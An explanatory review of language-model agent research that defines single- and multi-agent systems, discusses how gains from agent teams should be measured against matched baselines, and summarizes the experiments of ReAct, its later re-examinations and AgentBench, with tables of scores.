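# Multi-agent language-model frameworks for planning and communication: ReAct, AgentBench, MetaGPT and the evidence on whether teams beat single agents

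## What an agent is and when a system counts as multi-agent

An agent is a language model that acts, gets back the result and acts again. A multi-agent system is a program in which several language models, or several copies of one model, work on the same task, keep separate records of what they have done and pass text to one another. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave an early method for building a single agent. Other researchers soon combined agents into teams, often with job titles such as manager or analyst, and reported that the teams solved problems a single prompt did not. It is harder to tell whether teamwork caused the improvement, because a team makes many more calls to the model than one prompt does, and extra calls can raise scores even when no messages pass between them. The reported gains therefore mean little unless we know how each study defined an agent and a team,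 and what it compared the team with.

### Language models, tokens and context

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Developers first train it to predict the next word in a very large body of writing, according to the *Glossary* published by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, suggests counting a token as about three-quarters of an English word. Providers bill by the token, and researchers usually count tokens to measure the resources a system used on a task.

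The context is all the text a model can use when it produces its next output: the instructions, the question, everything earlier in the exchange and the output so far. The model's only other source of information is what it learned in training. The context has a maximum size, which is one million tokens for Claude Fable 5 according to Anthropic's *Context windows*. Accuracy and recall also fall as the context gets longer, which is one practical reason to divide work among several models, each with a shorter context.

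### The agent loop

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model. A program hands the model a history, which at the start contains only the task. The model writes an action, such as a web search or a command. The program carries out the action, adds both the action and its result (the observation) to the history, and calls the model again. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write one turn as

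$$\alpha_t = \pi(h_t), \qquad o_t = E(\alpha_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = h_t \oplus (\alpha_t, o_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the history at turn $t$, $\pi$ is the model's choice of action, $E$ is the environment that returns the observation, and $\oplus$ means "append". If the history outgrows the model's context window, the program has to cut part of it.

Kim and colleagues show a short run from Plancraft, a planning benchmark set in Minecraft, in which an agent has to make a diorite wall. On its first turn, the agent searches for the recipe and finds that a wall takes six blocks of diorite, laid two by three. On the second it moves diorite onto the crafting grid, and on the third it crafts the wall, which ends the task. The second action depends on the first observation, which the model can use only because it is now in the history.

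### One loop or several

Kim and colleagues define a single-agent system as one in which all perception, planning and action happen in one sequential loop, whatever tools the model uses. A multi-agent system has more than one such loop. In practice, a system is single-agent if every model call continues the same history, and multi-agent if two or more loops keep separate histories and the program exchanges or combines their outputs.

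*Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* (2026) defines a multi-agent system as two or more LLMs that collaborate on a task, usually in distinct roles. If "two or more LLMs" means different models, this definition would leave out most of the systems people call multi-agent. Most teams run every agent on the same underlying model and vary only the agents' instructions, tools and place in the sequence (Xu et al., 2026, *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*).

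Some systems look like teams but are single agents, because one model plays every role in one context. In Solo Performance Prompting, from *Unleashing the Emergent Cognitive Synergy in Large Language Models* (2023), a prompt tells one model to name the experts a task needs, propose a solution as a leader, comment on it as the experts, and revise it until all of them are satisfied.

Xu and colleagues took workflows designed for several agents and ran each one as a single conversation, adding the next role's instructions to the end of the history whenever the speaker changed. They proved that the single conversation produces the same distribution of transcripts as the separate agents if tools behave deterministically, the choice of next speaker depends only on the visible history, and the model's outputs are deterministic or share the same randomness. The proof assumes that every agent reads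 the full common history, so it does not cover agents that hold different information. They also tested workflows from AFlow, a program that designs teams automatically, with the small model GPT-4o mini playing every role. Running these workflows as a single conversation changed scores on six benchmarks by between −3.7 and +1.0 percentage points. The largest loss was on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several Wikipedia passages, where the estimated cost fell by 63%.

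Papers disagree on whether a model that criticizes its own work counts as one agent or several. Kim and colleagues count it as one, because the reflection happens inside the same loop. The survey *Multi-Agent Collaboration Mechanisms* (Tran, Dao and colleagues, 2025) lists a very similar arrangement as cooperation between agents. In that arrangement, an "actor" attempts the task, and an evaluator and a self-reflection model grade the attempt and write advice for the next one. Under the history test, which settles most such cases, a critic is the same agent if it continues the actor's record and a second agent if it starts from a blank one. Developers sometimes want a critic with a blank record. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, for example, recommends having code reviewed by a separate instance that has not read the conversation in which the code was written.

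Voting is harder to classify. In self-consistency, a program samples several independent answers from one model and takes the most common. Yao and colleagues used a majority vote over 21 samples as one of their baselines. The answers have separate histories and the program combines them, but each comes from a single call with no action or observation, so there is no loop. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a method for auditing such comparisons, offers a cleaner criterion based on whether any call receives the output of another line of work. No call does when a fixed rule counts the votes, so voting is a natural baseline for measuring the effect of communication. In a debate, every agent receives the others' answers before answering again, and these messages take the place of observations.

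Kim and colleagues count several tool-using agents that never communicate with each other as a multi-agent system, as long as something joins their outputs at the end. Under the *PACE* criterion, the same arrangement would be a single-agent system unless a model reads the joined outputs. Much the same system can therefore be the team in one paper and the baseline in the other.

Finally, some agents call other agents as if they were tools. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, the main agent can start a subagent that has its own context and returns only its result. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, the main agent passes the subagent nothing except a written prompt. The call looks like any other tool call in the main agent's history, but the subagent runs a second loop with a separate history, so the system is a team. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* distinguishes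 this pattern from a "handoff", in which a specialist takes over the conversation. If a handoff passes on the whole conversation, the instructions change but there is still one history, whereas passing on a filtered version creates a second.

### Four ways to connect a team

The pattern of who sends messages to whom is the team's topology. Kim and colleagues compared four, and later sections use their names.

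In an independent team, agents work in parallel without communicating, and an aggregator combines their outputs. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the aggregator only joins the outputs together, without voting or checking, so any difference from a single agent comes from parallel work alone. A centralized team has an orchestrator, an agent that splits the task, assigns the parts and assembles the results, often over several rounds, while the workers don't communicate with each other. Anthropic's research system is centralized. Its lead agent plans, creates subagents to search different aspects of a question at the same time, and uses their findings to decide whether to create more. In a decentralized team, every agent can message every other, and they try to reach agreement over successive rounds, as in a debate. A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also allows some messages between workers.

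Kim and colleagues found that teams took more turns than a single agent on the same task. This coordination overhead was 58% for independent teams, 263% for decentralized, 285% for centralized and 515% for hybrid ones.

### Planning, communication and agentic tasks

Planning means working out in text which steps should reach a goal, and revising those steps as results come in. In ReAct, the model writes "thoughts" between its actions. A thought changes nothing in the outside world, but it stays in the context and can influence later actions. In a team, planning also includes dividing the work. Communication means text that one agent writes and another reads. Kim and colleagues distinguish it from coordination, which means directing who does what.

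A single agent's plan stays in its history, but a team has to share its plan through messages, and the receiving agent doesn't get any details a message leaves out. Anthropic's engineers ran into this problem when their lead agent gave subagents instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent researched the 2021 automotive chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

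How much any of this matters depends on the task. Kim and colleagues call a task agentic when later actions depend on earlier observations, when important information stays hidden until the agent goes looking for it, and when the agent must change its strategy as it learns. They also put this as an inequality. If $R_{\text{loop}}$ is the best expected score with interaction and $R_{\text{pass}}$ the best from a single pass, the task is agentic when

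$$\frac{R_{\text{loop}} - R_{\text{pass}}}{R_{\text{loop}}} > \delta$$

for a threshold $\delta$ that depends on the task. HumanEval, a set of short programming problems with complete specifications, fails the test. SWE-bench Verified, in which a model must fix reported faults in real software projects, passes it, because the model has to find the relevant files and run the code. The border moves as models improve, and Kim and colleagues expect that some of today's agentic tasks will become solvable in one pass.

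They also criticize most evaluations of teams for using one-pass tasks, where independent mistakes tend to cancel out in a vote. In a long interactive run, a mistake on one turn changes the starting point for every later turn. A team's success at school mathematics is therefore weak evidence of how well it would repair software.

Writers on agents often mention ReAct, AgentBench and MetaGPT together, but the three are different kinds of work. ReAct is a way of prompting one model. AgentBench, from Liu and colleagues, is a benchmark that scores models on a fixed set of tasks in eight interactive environments. MetaGPT, from Hong and colleagues, assigns roles to several agents and arranges them like an assembly line, as Tran and colleagues describe it.

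| Work | Kind of work | Loops at work | What a high score is evidence for |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Prompting method | One | Mixing reasoning with action helps a single agent |
| AgentBench | Benchmark | One, for whichever model is under test | That model makes a capable agent |
| MetaGPT | Team framework | Several, in fixed roles | The whole framework works; crediting the teamwork takes a comparison with one agent |

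### What a gain is measured against

The weakest common baseline is the greedy single pass, in which one call produces one answer. If a team beats it, the gain may come from communication or just from making more attempts. Self-consistency partly addresses this by giving the single model several attempts too. A matched budget goes further by letting the single agent use as much of a stated resource as the team does. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi adds a fourth baseline, the frontier, which plots the single model's accuracy at many levels of resource use and takes the value at the team's level.

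The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion about whether debate helps. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalyzed results that Choi and colleagues published in 2025 for 14 model-benchmark pairs. On average, a single run got 67.0% correct, five agents debating got 71.5%, and a plain vote over five samples got 74.7%. The vote also took less computation than the debate, because it used only the answers the five agents had given before they began to debate.

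That last detail matters for the logic. A baseline that spent no more than the team and still did as well is enough to rule out a gain from communication at that budget. To credit communication with a gain, the team has to beat a baseline that spent at least as much as it did. Matching the number of agents to the number of samples does not achieve this, since agents in a debate also pay to read each other. If $K$ agents debate for $T$ rounds, and each agent reads the other agents' latest messages, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates that the debate costs as many tokens as

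$$k = KT + (T-1)\,K(K-1)\,r$$

independent samples, where $r$ is the share of one sample's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. With five agents, two rounds and $r = 0.5$, that makes 20 samples. A vote over five would be a fair match in headcount and a poor one in cost.

"Matched budget" can mean different things. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave both sides the same budget of thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers. Kim and colleagues matched the maximum number of iterations, but the amount of work still differed. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) reports Kim and colleagues' averages as 7.2 turns for the single agent and 27.7 for the centralized team. In that later paper's own experiments, each team run has a token limit that includes messages between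 agents, and a run can end when it reaches the limit.

Papers also report gains in two ways. A rise from 40% to 50% is a gain of 10 percentage points, or a relative gain of 25%. Kim and colleagues report relative changes. Their best-known figure, +80.8% for centralized teams on a financial analysis test, is a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%, or 28.2 points. Their +9.2% for decentralized teams on web browsing is a rise from 31.8% to 34.7%, or 2.9 points. Yao and colleagues report absolute differences, so their 34% improvement on ALFWorld, a text-based game, means 34 percentage points.

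## ReAct: experiments on one model that reasons and acts in turn

Many later systems, including MetaGPT, run a ReAct-style loop inside each agent, so ReAct's results measure how far one agent gets on its own.

Yao and colleagues wanted to combine two uses of language models that researchers had mostly studied separately. In chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it can't look anything up, so a made-up fact in an early step can cause errors in every later one. In the other use, a model chose actions in a game or on a website without writing out any reasoning about its goal.

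### How the method works

In the ordinary agent loop, the model picks each action from a set $A$ that the task allows. ReAct enlarges that set:

$$\hat{A} = A \cup L$$

Here $L$ is the set of all possible texts, and any text the model picks from $L$ is a thought. A thought produces no observation, and the program only appends the thought $\hat{a}_t$ to the context $c_t$, so that $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$.

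Since $L$ has no limit, an agent starting from nothing could hardly learn by trial and error which thoughts are worth writing. Yao and colleagues instead used Google's PaLM-540B, a model that already wrote sensible text, and left its parameters unchanged. They prompted it with a few examples in which a person had solved a task and typed out their thoughts alongside their actions.

For questions about facts, the agent had three actions. `search[entity]` returned the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page, or five similar titles if no such page existed. `lookup[string]` returned the next sentence on the page that contained the string, like a browser's find function. `finish[answer]` ended the task. The researchers deliberately made this search tool much weaker than the best of the time because they wanted the model to reason its way to the right page.

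One worked example asks for the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny (an episode of mountain building) extends into. In its first thought, the agent plans to search for the orogeny, find the area, then find the area's elevation. The search returns a general description that leaves out the eastern sector, so the agent looks up "eastern sector" on the same page and finds a sentence naming the High Plains. A search for "High Plains" shows that two regions share the name. The agent searches again for the one in the United States, reads that the land rises from around 1,800 to 7,000 feet, and finishes with that range. It needed the results of earlier steps to write the third and fourth queries.

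In these question tasks, the model writes a thought before every action. In games that can take fifty actions or more, the examples contain only occasional thoughts, and the model decides when to write one.

### Question answering and fact checking

The first experiments used HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, and FEVER, in which the model must label a claim as supported by Wikipedia, refuted by it, or impossible to settle from it. The model received only the question or claim, without supporting passages. Yao and colleagues made three baselines by deleting parts of ReAct's worked examples. Removing the thoughts and actions left plain answers, removing the actions left chain of thought, and removing the thoughts left an agent that only acts. They also built two hybrids. One ran ReAct first and fell back on a majority vote over 21 chain-of-thought samples if ReAct had no answer after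 seven steps (five on FEVER). The other took the vote first and turned to ReAct if the most common answer appeared in fewer than half the samples.

| Method (PaLM-540B) | HotpotQA, % exact match | FEVER, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain of thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Vote over 21 chains of thought | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Actions without thoughts | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
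| Vote first, then ReAct | 34.2 | 64.6 |
| ReAct first, then vote | 35.1 | 62.0 |

ReAct beat acting without written thoughts by about two points on both HotpotQA and FEVER. On HotpotQA, though, it scored below chain of thought, below answering directly, and six points below a majority vote over 21 answers sampled without access to Wikipedia. FEVER suited ReAct better, probably because true and false claims there can differ by a small detail that is easier to check than to remember, but it led the vote by only half a point. The budgets were also unequal, since the vote used 21 separate answers and ReAct used one run of a few steps.

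The hybrids are better evidence for ReAct. The better hybrid on each benchmark beat the vote by 1.7 points on HotpotQA and 4.2 on FEVER, and the hybrids needed only three to five samples to match the vote's score with 21. These results suggest that the model's memory and its searches fail on different questions. All of these scores were far below the 67.5 on HotpotQA and 89.5 on FEVER reached by specialized systems trained on the tasks.

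To find out why ReAct fell short on HotpotQA, Yao and colleagues labelled 200 transcripts by hand, 50 correct and 50 incorrect from each of ReAct and chain of thought. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of chain-of-thought failures and none of ReAct's. ReAct's most common failure was bad reasoning, at 47% against 16% for chain of thought. This included getting stuck repeating the same thought and action. Another 23% of ReAct's failures followed searches that returned nothing useful.

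The researchers also checked whether the correct answers had sound reasoning behind them. The reasoning was sound in 94% of ReAct's correct answers and 86% of chain of thought's. Multiplying each method's score by that share gives 25.8 for ReAct and 25.3 for chain of thought, which removes ReAct's two-point deficit. With 50 transcripts in each group, the estimate is too rough to put ReAct ahead, but it suggests that some of chain of thought's lead came from correct answers reached through unsound reasoning.

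The last experiment on these questions tested fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples. With the smaller PaLM models, of 8 and 62 billion parameters, ReAct prompting did worst of the four single-run methods on HotpotQA. Yao and colleagues then fine-tuned these models on 3,000 ReAct transcripts that had ended in correct answers, and did the same for the other methods. After fine-tuning, ReAct did best. The 8-billion model now beat every prompting method on the 62-billion one, and the 62-billion model beat every prompting method on PaLM-540B. Their explanation was that training on answers makes a model memorize facts, while training on searches teaches it a skill that carries over to new questions.

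### Household tasks and online shopping

The gains were much larger on tasks that require many actions. ALFWorld simulates a household through text commands, and a typical task is to examine a sheet of paper under a desk lamp. A game can have more than 50 locations and take an expert more than 50 steps. Yao and colleagues wrote three solved examples for each of six task types and made six prompts per type, one for each ordered pair of examples. They then ran 134 unseen games.

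The best ReAct prompt solved 71% of the games, the average one 57% and the worst 48%. The best prompt without thoughts solved 45%. The paper's headline gain of 34 points is over BUTLER, an older system that learned from 100,000 expert runs per task type and solved 37%. The effect of thoughts is better measured by the 26-point gap between the best prompts with and without them. The ReAct prompts differed only in which two examples they used and in what order, yet their scores varied by 23 points.

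Yao and colleagues also tested whether the content of the thoughts mattered. They rewrote the examples so that the thoughts only restated the goal and the current subgoal, leaving out any judgment about whether a subgoal was complete or where an object was likely to be. The best prompt of this kind solved 53% of the tasks.

WebShop is a simulated shopping site with 1.18 million real products, where the agent has to buy an item that meets a written request. Given one worked example, ReAct met every requirement in 40.0% of 500 requests, compared with 30.1% for the same agent without thoughts and 28.7% for a system trained with imitation learning and then reinforcement learning. Human experts succeeded on 59.6%.

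ReAct did slightly better with OpenAI's GPT-3, which solved 78.4% of the ALFWorld games using the prompts that had worked best for PaLM. But Yao and colleagues reported no GPT-3 run without thoughts, so their evidence that thoughts help comes only from PaLM.

### A re-examination with altered examples

Two years later, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) returned to ALFWorld with newer models in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, changing one aspect of the worked examples at a time. An expanded version, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), added WebShop, more models and the baseline without thoughts. The researchers ran the two GPT-3.5 models on all 134 games but GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on only 60, to save money. Running 134 games used about 14 million input tokens but only 150,000 output tokens, because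 the program resends the whole history after every action.

Some of the changes concerned the thoughts. In one variant the researchers gathered all of an example's thoughts into a single plan at the start. In another they replaced each thought with a placebo, an instruction to take a deep breath and work step by step. Other changes concerned how closely the examples resembled the test. The original prompts always showed two solved tasks of the same type as the one to be solved, such as two heating tasks before a heating task. The researchers swapped one or both for tasks of a different type. These are the success rates in the 2025 version:

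| Model | No thoughts | ReAct | One plan at the start | Placebo thoughts | One example of another type | Both of another type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.3 | 27.6 | 46.6 | 30.0 | 28.3 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44.0 | 50.7 | 61.9 | 41.0 | 17.9 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 70.0 | 26.7 | 40.0 | 36.6 | 20.0 | 3.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3 | 56.6 | 50.0 | 30.0 | 60.0 | 6.6 |

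All three GPT models did better with the whole plan at the start than with thoughts spread among the actions. GPT-4 did far better with no thoughts at all. Examples containing failed actions, with no advice on what to do instead, raised GPT-4's score from 26.7% to 60%. GPT-3.5 Instruct followed a thought with an invalid command 40% of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo 80% of the time.

With both examples drawn from another task type, every model's success rate fell below 7%. Verma and colleagues also tried more similar pairs of tasks. When GPT-3.5 Instruct saw examples of placing one object and had to place two, its success rate dropped from 52% to 9%. When it saw examples of heating tasks, which include putting food into a microwave, and only had to put an object somewhere, the rate dropped from 18% to 0%. They concluded that the models were imitating the examples rather than reasoning about the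 household, and that much of their success depended on the person writing the prompt.

### How far the criticism reaches

Performance drops with unfamiliar examples partly because the model hasn't seen the commands it needs. The ALFWorld prompt doesn't list the commands, so a model can learn the wording the game accepts only from the examples. If those cover only putting tasks, it has never seen the command for heating something. The criticism still holds for the move from one-object examples to two-object tasks, which needs no new command. The researchers' prompt with six examples, one for each task type, did about as well as the original prompt on the models that could fit it. A prompt writer therefore doesn't need to know which type is coming if the examples cover all of them.

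To test whether models cope with synonyms, Verma and colleagues replaced 36 words in the examples ("cabinet" became "cupboard", for instance), but the replacement also changed letters inside other words. Because "pen" became "ballpointpen", the printed prompt has "oballpointpen" instead of "open", and it also has "saucepanato" instead of "potato". GPT-3.5 Turbo fell to 1.6% with this prompt, while GPT-3.5 Instruct and Claude 3 Opus scored 47.6% and 50%. The low scores may show only that some models copied "oballpointpen", a command the game doesn't recognize.

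Claude 3 Opus, which had the best ReAct score of the group, is also the model that behaved most as Yao and colleagues would have predicted. Placebo thoughts cut its success rate from 56.6% to 30%. Its 13-point advantage over acting without thoughts is weaker evidence, because with 60 games a score near 50% is uncertain by about 13 points either way. (Bhambri and colleagues print margins of about 10 points, which would be right for 100 games.)

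Output format also affected the scores. The Claude models scored zero until the researchers added an instruction to write only the action, and the same instruction cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's score to 1%. GPT-4o scored zero in every ALFWorld condition, with or without thoughts, because it kept adding explanations to its commands. On WebShop, no model got above 8% in any variant, compared with 40% in the 2022 test. Scores that low can't separate good prompts from bad ones. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that their randomly chosen requests were too unlike the example, but the 2022 test also used a single example for 500 requests. Nobody can rerun the original experiment to explain the gap, because Google has retired PaLM.

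Bhambri and colleagues' re-examination makes it hard to credit ReAct's ALFWorld results to placing thoughts between actions. In that game, the plan for each task type is nearly the same every time, so a model can write it at the start. They acknowledge that moving the thoughts to the start works only because the environment doesn't change on its own. They did not retest HotpotQA or FEVER, where the next search often depends on what the last one returned.

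### The loop in models trained to use it

In 2022 the examples in the prompt had to teach the model how to format an action and to reason before acting. Developers now train much of this into the model, so an agent's prompt can describe the tools instead of showing solved tasks. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (MiniMax, 2026) describes training models by reinforcement learning on long agent runs whose results a program or another model can check. Anthropic's developer documentation calls the pattern "interleaved thinking". The model reasons between tool calls and considers each result before acting on it, and in adaptive mode Claude does this without the developer requesting it. The survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) calls alternating reasoning and action the canonical control loop for prompting-based tool use.

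Explicit ReAct formats are also still in use. *GPTNT* (2026), a benchmark in which agents cooperate in a bomb-defusal game, requires each model to write a block of free text for its thoughts, which may be empty, and then a block containing the action. The thoughts come first because a model produces text from left to right, so only what comes before an action can influence it.

A plain loop of this kind can now do work that it could not do in 2022. In *DeReAct*, Vohra, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran one on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software tasks, and on GAIA, a set of questions that require finding information and using tools. With Claude Opus 4.5, which is no longer Anthropic's newest model, the loop solved 65.9% of the software tasks and 61.6% of the questions, with one attempt at each.

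Vohra and colleagues then added two more model calls around the loop. A "Critic" could block an action before it ran, and a "Context Manager" kept a summary of verified facts and prevented the agent from finishing until those facts supported its answer. They describe this as splitting up one agent. But neither addition reads the main model's running history, so by the history test the result is closer to a small team.

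| Main model | GAIA: plain loop | GAIA: change | SWE-bench Verified: plain loop | SWE-bench Verified: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 34.9% | +6.5 points | 37.0% | +7.0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.3% | +4.2 points | 48.9% | +5.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61.6% | +1.0 point | 65.9% | −0.3 points |

The extra checks helped the weaker models and made almost no difference to the strongest. They also showed that agents sometimes reach correct answers without good grounds, as the 2022 transcripts had. Vohra and colleagues looked at GAIA runs where the Context Manager had rejected an answer from Opus at least once and the full system eventually failed. The plain loop got 15.6% of those right, but only a fifth of these correct answers were based on evidence the agent had found.

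Żywot, Chen and de Rijke (2026), in *Can Small Agent Collaboration Beat a Single Big LLM?*, varied reasoning and tools separately on GAIA with Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. Tools gave the largest and most consistent gains, and a 4-billion-parameter model with tools could beat a 32-billion-parameter model without them.

Forcing a model to think before every step can make it perform worse. Li, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Thinking Makes LLM Agents Introverted* with simulated customers of a shop and an airline and with a phone assistant. Some agents had to call a "thinking" function before each reply or tool call, and others had to begin with a ReAct-style thought. On the 50 airline tasks, requiring the function call lowered GPT-5's success rate from 50% to 42%, a difference of only four tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 58% to 20%. DeepSeek-V3.1 gained about four points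 there but lost almost seven in the shop. Agents forced to think gave customers shorter replies and less information, such as fewer of the available flights, and some customers then chose badly. Instructing the agents to share what they had found improved the results.

Robot-like tasks show a similar split. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026) found that switching on the thinking modes of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 improved planning and perception but made precise movements such as alignment less successful. Anthropic has recommended a separate "think" tool, where the model can write down a thought, for long chains of tool calls and settings with detailed rules, but not for simple cases. Li and colleagues' customer-service tasks have detailed rules, so that advice can't fully explain the split. Results may also differ between a model that chooses when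 to stop and think and one that must do so every time.

Developers also disagree about how long thoughts should stay in the context. In *DeepTool* (2026), a model trained to reason between tool calls did better on all seven benchmarks when the program kept its earlier thoughts in the context than when it kept only the tool results. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), MiniMax complained that many applications drop earlier thoughts, partly because a widely used OpenAI interface had no way to send them back.

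Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, got a different result by deleting reasoning selectively. After each step, they removed the most predictable 80% of paragraphs in the agent's latest reasoning and kept every action and observation. Across 260 office, coding, security and web tasks with DeepSeek V4 Flash, the average score rose slightly, from 0.699 to 0.718, and the agent read 25.5% fewer tokens.

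Wang and colleagues argue that a thought matters as long as it is the only place a conclusion is stored. The agent later had to rework or replan in 67.3% of cases when a conclusion existed only in its reasoning, compared with 36.2% when the conclusion was also in a file, in code or in a tool's output. In a controlled test, deleting the latest reasoning lowered the score, but deleting it after the agent had written the relevant code to disk had no effect.

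## AgentBench and the benchmarks that followed it

Yao and colleagues tried one way of prompting, mostly on one model. In *AgentBench*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023) ran 27 models through eight interactive environments with one simple way of prompting, to find out which models could work as agents at all. Most earlier tests covered a single environment. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, a review of 27 papers on agent failures, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) count AgentBench among the first to cover a diverse set of environments.

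### Eight environments and one prompt

Three of the environments require code or formal queries. In the operating system tasks, the agent types commands into a Linux shell to answer a question or make a change, such as setting files to read-only. In the database tasks, it writes SQL, a language for querying tables. In the knowledge graph tasks, it uses a few search functions to answer questions from Freebase, a store of about three billion facts.

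Three more are games. The agent commands a team of fish in a card game called Aquawar, works out the story behind a strange event by asking a host yes-or-no questions, and does household chores in ALFWorld. The last two are on the web. In WebShop the agent buys products, and in Mind2Web it chooses what to click, type or select on pages from many websites. Yao and colleagues also used the ALFWorld and WebShop simulations.

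AgentBench's test set has 1,091 tasks. The prompt describes the job and the permitted actions, usually with a worked example, and the model writes a thought and an action in a single turn. The worked example for the operating-system tasks asks how many files are in the directory `/etc`. The agent first lists the files, but the program cuts off the output because it is too long. The agent then writes that it needs a script to count them, runs one, gets 220 and submits that number. It has eight turns for each operating-system task, and a script checks either the final answer or the state of the machine.

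AgentBench gave each model one attempt per task. Liu and colleagues left out voting, self-reflection and search over alternatives because they wanted to test the cheapest and most common way of deploying an agent. When the history grew past about 3,500 tokens, the program dropped the oldest turns, kept the task description and added a note of how many messages were missing. A household task takes about 35 turns, so an agent could lose its record of which cupboards it had already searched. Claude Fable 5's context window is nearly 300 times the 3,500-token limit.

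### The overall score

The environments differed greatly in difficulty. The average model scored 30.7 in web shopping and 3.5 on the puzzles, so in a plain average the shopping scores would have swamped the rest. Liu and colleagues therefore divided each model's score in an environment by the average of all 27 models there, and averaged the eight ratios:

$$\text{overall}(m) = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{e=1}^{8} \frac{s_{m,e}}{\bar{s}_e}$$

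Here $s_{m,e}$ is model $m$'s score in environment $e$, and $\bar{s}_e$ is the average score in that environment. These are the numbers for GPT-4:

| Environment | Test tasks | What the score measures | GPT-4 | Average of 27 models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 144 | Success rate | 42.4 | 10.8 | 3.93 |
| Database | 300 | Success rate | 32.0 | 13.0 | 2.46 |
| Knowledge graph | 150 | Overlap with the correct answers | 58.8 | 13.9 | 4.23 |
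| Card game | 20 | Reward from matches | 74.5 | 12.0 | 6.21 |
| Puzzles | 50 | Share of the story recovered | 16.6 | 3.5 | 4.74 |
| Household | 50 | Success rate | 78.0 | 13.0 | 6.00 |
| Web shopping | 200 | Reward for the purchase | 61.1 | 30.7 | 1.99 |
| Web browsing | 177 | Share of correct steps | 29.0 | 11.6 | 2.50 |

The eight ratios add up to 32.06, so their average is 4.01. GPT-4 therefore scored about four times as high as the average model of 2023. The score is not the share of tasks GPT-4 solved, because several environments award partial credit.

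Dividing by the average also gives the hardest environments the most weight. One extra point on the puzzles raises the overall score almost nine times as much as one extra point in web shopping. A model that scored 100 in every environment would get about 10.1 overall, with more than a third of that coming from the puzzles. Liu and colleagues fixed the weights for future use, so anyone who follows their method still measures new models against the average of those 27 models.

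Small samples also make the overall score less certain. The card game and the household tasks supply 38% of GPT-4's total from only 70 tasks, and its 78% score on the 50 household tasks is uncertain by about 11 points either way. The overall score also does not show how unevenly a model performs across tasks. Claude 2 came second overall with 2.49 despite scoring zero in web browsing, and GPT-3.5 Turbo beat GPT-4 on the database tasks and web shopping.

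### What the 2023 models could and couldn't do

GPT-4 had the best score in six of AgentBench's eight environments. The eight commercial models averaged 2.15 overall, and the 19 open-weight models averaged 0.51. The best open-weight model, CodeLlama 34B, scored 0.96, below the weakest commercial model's 1.25. Liu and colleagues lacked the computing power to test open-weight models above 70 billion parameters.

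AgentBench reports some surprising comparisons between open models. Llama 2 scored about the same with 70 billion parameters as with 13 billion (0.78 against 0.77), which the paper attributes to too little training for the larger version. Extra training on code helped with some tasks and hurt with others. The 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama scored 43.8 in web shopping, compared with 25.3 for Llama 2 of the same size, but it scored zero in the card game, where Llama 2 scored 26.4.

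Liu and colleagues also recorded how the runs ended, as percentages across all models. The few runs missing from this table exceeded a model's context limit.

| Environment | Ended normally | Ran out of turns or got stuck | Invalid format | Invalid action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 75.0 | 23.9 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Database | 37.9 | 8.0 | 53.3 | 0.0 |
| Knowledge graph | 30.1 | 67.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
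| Card game | 51.2 | 0.0 | 38.5 | 10.2 |
| Puzzles | 14.0 | 82.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Household | 13.1 | 22.1 | 0.0 | 64.1 |
| Web shopping | 54.9 | 27.8 | 17.2 | 0.0 |
| Web browsing | 56.6 | 35.0 | 0.0 | 8.4 |

Three-quarters of the operating system runs ended normally, but the average success rate was 10.8%, so most runs finished with a wrong result. Many runs used up their turns, which Liu and colleagues took as a sign of weak reasoning over long tasks. That explanation fits the knowledge graph tasks better than the puzzles, where an agent gets credit for whatever part of the story it has worked out by the last round.

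The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 78% of the household tasks in AgentBench but only 26.7% in Bhambri and colleagues' ReAct runs, perhaps partly because AgentBench lists the commands the game allows. This 50-point gap between two prompts for the same model and game is larger than most gains that builders of agent teams report.

AgentBench compares models, not frameworks. None of its environments includes a team of agents, so its results are not evidence for or against teams. (The card game has an opponent, but it is a fixed program.) The scores are also out of date, because developers have long since replaced the models tested.

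### Whether passing a test means doing the task

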